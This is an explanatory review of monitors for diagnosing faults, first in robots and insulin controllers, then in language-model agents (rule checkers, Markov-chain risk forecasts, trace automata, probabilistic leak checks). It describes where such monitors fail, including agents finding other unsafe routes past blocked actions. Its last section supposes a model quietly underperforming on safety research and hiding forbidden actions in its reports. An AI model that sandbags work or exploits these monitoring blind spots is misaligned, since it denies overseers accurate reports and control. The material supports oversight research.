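Many robots now run on learned policies that outsiders cannot inspect. Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026), in *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, tested whether an external monitor can find a faulty sensor from such a policy's inputs and actions alone. They fitted a simpler model that predicts the policy's joint commands as a regular gait plus a correction from each sensor. When a correction is unusual for that point in the stride, the monitor adds up how much each sensor contributed to it and identifies the sensor with the highest total as faulty.

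On a simulated four-legged robot, the monitor identified the right sensor for 27 of 37 faults, such as offsets, drift and stuck readings. Choosing the sensor with the most unusual readings was correct for only 8, while a method that needs access to the policy's internals was correct for 33. The researchers had picked ten of the faults partly because early versions of their method did well on them, but the monitor also identified the right sensor for 19 of the other 27.

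The researchers then replaced or corrected readings from the sensor diagnosed as faulty before they reached the policy. The robot walked successfully in 429 of 640 runs, compared with 259 without repair and 451 when the researchers told the program which sensor was broken. The program's diagnoses came from earlier runs with the same fault. When the monitor had to detect, diagnose and repair the fault within one run, the robot walked successfully in 382.

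The monitor raised no alarms in 64 fault-free runs, some of which included a strong push, so it did not misclassify this change in the environment as a sensor fault. With only 64 runs, the true false-alarm rate could still be over 5%. The monitor can attribute faults only to sensors. Ziegler and colleagues did not test a weak motor, but if one caused unusual corrections, the monitor would attribute them to whichever sensor contributed most.

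*Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion* (2026) handles motor failures by training a network on simulated examples labelled with the fault. The network receives a history of readings because a single reading does not always reveal a failure.

### Test actions

If two causes produce the same readings during normal work, a different action may tell them apart. *Robust Fault Diagnosis by Optimal Input Design for Self-sensing Systems* (2017) calls this active fault diagnosis, as opposed to passive diagnosis, which adds no test signal. Driving the inspection robot past an empty junction once at full speed exposes a sensor stuck on "slowed". Braking on a dry floor separates worn brakes from a wet floor, but it takes more trials because worn brakes may fail only some of the time. Brakes that fail on two of nine commands would still work 18 times in a row about 1% of the time.

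Test signals are especially useful when a feedback controller hides the differences between causes. In *Online input design for discrimination of linear models using concave minimization* (2024), five candidate models of a controlled system were too similar for reliable diagnosis in normal operation. Adding a test signal made diagnosis possible while the system still roughly followed its target.

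*A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (Han, Taheri and colleagues, 2025) describes a space robot that chooses movements to help diagnose its own faults. The robot navigates around an asteroid by camera and checks, for example, how many recognizable points each image contains. A low count could mean a damaged camera or a featureless patch of ground. The program predicts the distribution of the check's results for each possible fault and movement. It then favours movements for which the distributions differ most between faults, as measured by KL divergence, with a penalty for straying from the mission.

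Suppose a normal image contains 100 such points and the current one contains 20. After the robot turns towards rockier ground, the count should return to about 100 if the ground was the problem and stay near 20 if the camera is damaged. In the demonstration, the robot made this kind of turn itself and correctly distinguished between sensor damage, moving scenes and poor viewing conditions. The method assumes that only one fault is present at a time and that the designers have listed it.

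### Why the response depends on the cause

If the agent's policy has changed, the remedy is to stop the agent or restore its previous software, but neither would fix worn brakes. If only the speed sensor has failed, the robot can continue with another sensor. If the floor is wet, the robot should drive more slowly until someone dries the floor.

Responding to the wrong fault can make matters worse. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* advises giving a noisy sensor less weight, and estimating and subtracting the error of a biased one. If the brakes have failed but the filter wrongly identifies the speed sensor as faulty, either measure makes the robot discount correct readings that show it going too fast.

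Beneyto and colleagues simulated patients who announced exercise but then did not exercise. The controller had reduced insulin in preparation, and without a diagnosis it kept the reduction for hours. When the monitor found no sign of exercise, it restored the normal settings. This raised the median share of time in the target range of 3.9 to 10 mmol/L from 38% to 62% over the following 11 hours, with no dangerously low glucose. The researchers also warn that a false report of a misjudged meal could trigger a harmful change of settings.

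When the cause is unknown, an operator can look for a response that is safe under every remaining explanation. For the inspection robot, that may mean parking it. An artificial pancreas has no such response. When it reads 14 mmol/L after a meal, the patient needs insulin if the reading is correct. If the sensor reads far too high, the same dose could be dangerous, and if the catheter is blocked, the dose will not arrive. A finger-prick blood test can show within a minute whether the sensor is wrong, before anyone changes the dose.

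## How does this monitoring work for language-model agents?

A language-model agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line, an email account or a web browser. To use a tool, the model writes a request, known as a tool call. A program carries out the request and returns the result to the model as text. The monitor receives the tool calls, their results and the state of the environment, such as which files exist, rather than sensor readings. Software produces this record, so it contains little random noise, but it can still leave out facts that matter. Judging what the text means also often requires another model, which can itself make mistakes.

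Developers usually state the intended behaviour of language-model agents as rules rather than action probabilities. A language model does assign a probability to each word it might write, but these probabilities describe its likely behaviour rather than the intended behaviour. To write a probabilistic policy, someone would have to decide how often a good assistant should, for example, search the web before answering a particular email. This is hard because the situation includes the whole conversation, which rarely repeats, and the same action can take many forms. A rule such as "never send money to a stranger without asking" is much easier to write. A monitor can check whether the agent has broken such a rule, or estimate the probability that it will.

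### Checking rules step by step

*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a small language for writing rules of this kind. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. The rule triggers when the agent is about to make the transfer, checks whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, asks the user for confirmation. Other enforcements stop the agent, make it take a predefined action, or have the model re-examine its plan. In tests, AgentSpec prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household agents.

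The accuracy of such a monitor depends on its rules. When OpenAI's o1 model wrote the rules for the household agents, about 96% of the actions the rules flagged were unsafe, but the rules caught only 71% of the unsafe actions. Translating a requirement into formal language can also change its meaning. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 25% to 34% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

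Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its task safely. In one study covered by the survey, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, since each rests on only one or two studies.

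Step-by-step checks can also come too late. Suppose a household agent must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The rule allows it to turn on the stove and to fetch a package from the porch. The agent breaks the rule only when the ten minutes are up, and by then the pot may have boiled dry.

### Predicting a violation

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) uses this stove example to introduce a monitor that estimates the risk in advance. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a symbolic state. The program converts recorded runs into sequences of these states and counts the transitions between them to build a Markov chain, a model in which the probability of the next state depends only on the present one.

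The table shows a small chain of this kind, with invented counts from 30 runs that all start in the kitchen with the stove on. ProbGuard normally adds one to the count of every possible transition so that a transition missing from the recordings does not get zero probability.

| Present state | Next state | Count | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the kitchen, stove on | Stove off, task finished | 28 | 29/40 = 0.725 |
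| In the kitchen, stove on | Away for less than ten minutes | 10 | 11/40 = 0.275 |
| Away for less than ten minutes | In the kitchen, stove on | 8 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Away for less than ten minutes | Away for ten minutes (violation) | 2 | 3/12 = 0.25 |

Let K be the probability that the agent never breaks the rule if it is now in the kitchen, and A the same probability if it is away. Then

K = 0.725 + 0.275 · A,  A = 0.75 · K.

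The solution is K ≈ 0.91 and A ≈ 0.69. The monitor acts when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold θ. With θ = 0.9, the monitor does nothing while the agent is in the kitchen and warns the agent as soon as it leaves. With θ = 0.95, it would raise an alarm at the start of every run, and with θ = 0.6 it would give no warning.

Even at the sensible threshold, the monitor often raises an alarm when no violation would have followed. In the recorded runs, the agent came back in time after eight of its ten departures. The estimate of 0.69 is consistent with this, because it means the agent will probably stay safe. Whether to interrupt the agent depends on how bad a needless interruption is compared with a fire.

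### Warning times on the road

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues first tested ProbGuard on Apollo, a driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. ProbGuard needs only a sequence of states, so it works with any kind of agent. For rules with a deadline, such as stopping within ten seconds at a yellow light, it adds a countdown to the state. The researchers learned a separate chain for each scenario from 30 runs. The table gives the average number of seconds between the warning and the violation.

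| Rule in each scenario | θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 | 15.84 | 15.84 |
| Stop close to a red light | 13.41 | 13.41 | 13.41 |
| Stop close to a red light | 0.01 | 0.01 | 15.15 |
| Stop close to a red light | 6.22 | 9.33 | 21.06 |
| Do not collide | 0.34 | 1.76 | 23.87 |
| Do not collide | 12.57 | 23.02 | 38.66 |
| Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
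| False alarms on safe runs | 0% | 75% | 100% |

ProbGuard warned of every violation. Its longest warnings came at θ = 0.7, but they are weak evidence that it can predict violations, because at that threshold it also raised an alarm on every safe run. A monitor that raised an alarm at the start of every run would detect just as many violations and warn of them even earlier. The useful results are at θ = 0.3, where there were no false alarms, but three of the seven warnings came less than a second before the violation, which is too late for most responses.

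The right threshold also depends on where the training runs come from. The researchers took their scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations, so the learned risks are far higher than in ordinary driving. In a difficult left turn, the estimated risk of a collision was 47% for a slow car with a clear road and 57% when it had to yield to another vehicle. A threshold of 0.5 separates these two cases, but an operator would hardly accept a 47% risk on a real road.

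### Results for household agents

The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. ProbGuard either stopped a risky run or added a warning to the model's prompt and let it continue.

| Response to an alarm | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop, θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
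| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the model, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping runs makes them safer partly because a stopped agent takes no further actions. A program that stopped runs early at random would reduce unsafe runs and completed tasks in the same proportion. With θ = 0.5, ProbGuard reduced unsafe runs by 47% and completed tasks by 31%. Its estimates therefore provide some information about which runs are dangerous, but not much.

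Warning the model worked much better, keeping 80% of the completions and only 35% of the unsafe runs. A false alarm does less harm because the agent can check the stove and carry on. The method relies on the model to respond sensibly, so it offers little protection against an agent that ignores warnings.

### Limits of the abstraction and the training runs

The symbolic states determine what the monitor can distinguish. In the stove example, an agent that left a minute ago and one that left nine minutes ago are in the same state, so the monitor gives both a 69% chance of staying safe. Adding a fact such as "away for more than five minutes" would separate them, but each extra yes-or-no fact can double the number of states, leaving fewer observations for each state.

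The invented chain is based on only ten departures, two of which ended in a violation, so the 95% confidence interval for the probability of that transition runs from about 3% to 56%. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculate how many runs they would need to be 95% confident that an estimated safety probability is within 0.1 of the true one. They would need between 185 and 1,016 runs for driving and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks, where they ask for a stronger guarantee. They used 30 in each case. Even the larger numbers of runs would limit only sampling error, not errors caused by leaving something important out of the states.

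For driving, they also had to drop the added counts, because the car's symbolic state rarely changes from one control cycle to the next. Without those counts, any transition missing from the recordings is treated as impossible. If a dangerous transition occurs in one run in 50, there is a 55% chance that none of 30 runs will contain it.

ProbGuard's chain predicts how the agent usually behaves but does not test whether that behavior has changed. If an update makes the agent leave the kitchen twice as often, ProbGuard will keep using the old probabilities. A sequential test running alongside it could check whether new transitions still fit the chain.

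### Learning while the agent works

*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) keeps its model current by learning it while the agent runs. It records each tool call and its result, updates a Markov decision process, and periodically recalculates quantities such as the chance of success and the expected number of steps left. Unlike ProbGuard's Markov chain, a Markov decision process separates the agent's choices from their uncertain results. The proof of concept monitors RepairAgent, a language-model agent that fixes bugs. A very high expected number of steps left would suggest that the agent is stuck in a loop.

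Because the model separates the agent's choices from their results, the probability of success depends on which choices are assumed. Koohestani proposes predicting whether the agent will fix the bug from the maximum probability of success, which assumes the best possible choices. Suppose one tool would succeed 80% of the time and another 20%, and the agent picks the worse tool nine times out of ten. The maximum is 80%, but the agent's actual chance of success is 26%.

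A model that keeps learning also learns from deviations. Suppose an agent runs the tests before 90 of its first 100 code changes and then stops testing altogether. After 50 more changes, the model estimates that it tests 60% of the time. This estimate fits the whole record but doesn't show that the rate fell from 90% to zero. To detect the drop, the monitor has to keep the old model for comparison. Koohestani reports no detection or false-alarm rates, and developers still have to define the states by hand.

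### Why a high score can mean little

*Automata from Agent Traces* describes a simpler model, with one state for each type of action the agent has just taken. Across twelve collections of runs, these models had between 7 and 43 states. On SWE-agent, the monitor that tracks repeated cycles and the number of distinct states achieved an F1 score of 0.904. In terms of precision, the share of flagged runs that really fail, and recall, the share of failing runs that the monitor flags, this score is

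F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

A monitor that flagged every run would have a slightly higher F1, 0.914, because 84.3% of the runs failed. Its precision would be 0.843 and its recall 1. The paper also reports a lift (precision divided by the overall failure rate) of only 1.02, so a flagged run is barely more likely to fail than the average run.

In 1,000 such runs, 843 would fail and 157 would succeed. The monitor has a precision of 85.9% and a recall of 95.5%, so it would flag about 805 of the failures and 132 of the successes. The next table compares it with a stricter version that uses only the cycle rate.

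| Monitor | Failing runs flagged | Successful runs flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag every run | 100% | 100% | 0.914 |
| Cycles and distinct states | 95.5% | about 84% | 0.904 |
| Cycle rate above 0.917 | 38.9% | about 10% | 0.553 |

The stricter monitor has the lowest F1 but is by far the best at distinguishing failures from successes. The standard monitor raises its alarm, on average, 32% of the way through a run. Stopping the agent at that point would save a lot of computation, but it would also end most of the runs that were going to succeed.

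For an airline customer-service agent, the standard monitor had a lower F1 (0.776) but a higher lift (1.27). It flagged 79% of the failing runs and about 37% of the successful ones. On retail tasks the lift was 0.95, so flagged runs failed slightly less often than average. Warning signs also vary between tasks. Failing SWE-agent runs contain about twice as many loops as successful ones, but on the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, successful runs loop more.

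### Combining uncertain judgements

The monitors described so far treat the facts about each step as known, but for many rules those facts are uncertain. If an agent may not send confidential data outside the company, the monitor has to determine whether a file is confidential, and a classifier may give only a probability. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine such judgements into one probability that the agent will break the rule.

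Rounding each judgement to yes or no loses information. In one example, an agent is about to send text based on two messages, one with a 0.45 probability of containing secret information and the other with a 0.25 probability. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message treats both as harmless. But the probability that at least one contains a secret is 0.59 if the two judgements are independent, and could be as high as 0.70.

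In a longer example, an agent removes sensitive data from file a, merges the result with file b and emails it to an outsider. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and the removal tool fails with probability 0.1. If these facts are independent, the probability that sensitive data survives in file a is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the probability of a leak is

0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

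However, the tool's failures may all occur when file a is sensitive, so the probability of both could be as high as 0.1. If this never happens when file b is sensitive, the two risks add up to 0.3. A monitor that blocks any action with a risk of 0.3 or more would stop the email in this worst case but allow it under independence. The gap between the two estimates grows when an agent repeats a step. Under independence, running the removal tool twice cuts its failure rate from 10% to 1%, but if it misses the same item both times, the rate is still 10%.

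Calculating the exact worst-case risk requires considering every combination of facts, and each new fact doubles the number of combinations. Solko-Breslin and colleagues instead track only single facts and pairs of facts. The resulting estimate is never below the true worst case, and calculating it took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average for the agent tasks. On two sets of agent runs, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was above the allowed limit, and almost none of its blocks were unnecessary. On one of the sets, a version that used the same upper limits for each fact but assumed the facts were independent missed 4% to 17% of the actions that should have been blocked.

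This experiment tests the calculation, not how well the monitor prevents leaks. The researchers generated the classifiers' probabilities at random and compared the results with the exact worst-case risk. The method also becomes less useful in long runs. If an agent merges 20 files that each have a 5% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 64% if the risks were independent. The monitor would then block the action almost regardless of what the files contained.

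### When the decisive fact is not yet visible

A monitor cannot predict a violation before the record contains the fact that makes the action wrong. Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram (2026), in *The Agent Knew*, tested this with pairs of tasks that differ in a single fact, such as whether the agent has permission to shut down a group of computers. Until the agent reads that fact, both versions produce any given record with the same probability, so no method can tell them apart. The same argument applied to the inspection robot's worn brakes and wet floor. Monitors had AUCs of 0.48 to 0.51 before the fact appeared, no better than guessing, and 0.77 to 0.95 afterwards.

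The limit also applies to monitors that read the model's reasoning or internal activations, since both depend only on what the model has received. It does not apply to a monitor with its own access to the facts, which could, for example, look up who controls the computers and flag the task before the agent had read anything.

A forecast from the model's activations had an AUC of only 0.58 immediately after the agent read the fact, but 0.94 once the agent had finished reasoning and was about to make the tool call. A second language model that read the agent's written reasoning did equally well at that point. The best time to check is therefore just before a tool call runs, which requires a system that can hold the call until the check is finished.

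### Deviations that break no rule

An agent can also deviate from its policy when every step is allowed. Suppose a language model puts less effort into one kind of research and does not report this. On matched coding tasks, it completes 10% of the graded items when the work is described as safety research and 16% when it is described as research to make models more capable. No single tool call breaks a rule, so a monitor that checks calls one at a time raises no alarm.

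A single run provides almost no evidence of such a gap, because an unfinished item is only 1.07 times as probable at a completion rate of 10% as at 16%. The KL divergence is about 0.015 per item, so a sequential test with a threshold of 100 would need about 300 items, even if both rates were known exactly and the items were independent. Items in the same task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real number would be higher.

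The matched tasks also replace a written policy. Nobody has to decide what share of items a good agent should complete, because the agent's own completion rate under the other description is the standard. Without that comparison, a completion rate of 10% might only mean that the tasks were hard.

The comparison does not show why the agent does less. An agent that openly declined some of the work would also complete fewer items, so researchers have to compare the agent's work with its own report of that work to detect concealment. Fayyazi and colleagues do this for forbidden actions, using a judge model that checks each final report against the environment's log.
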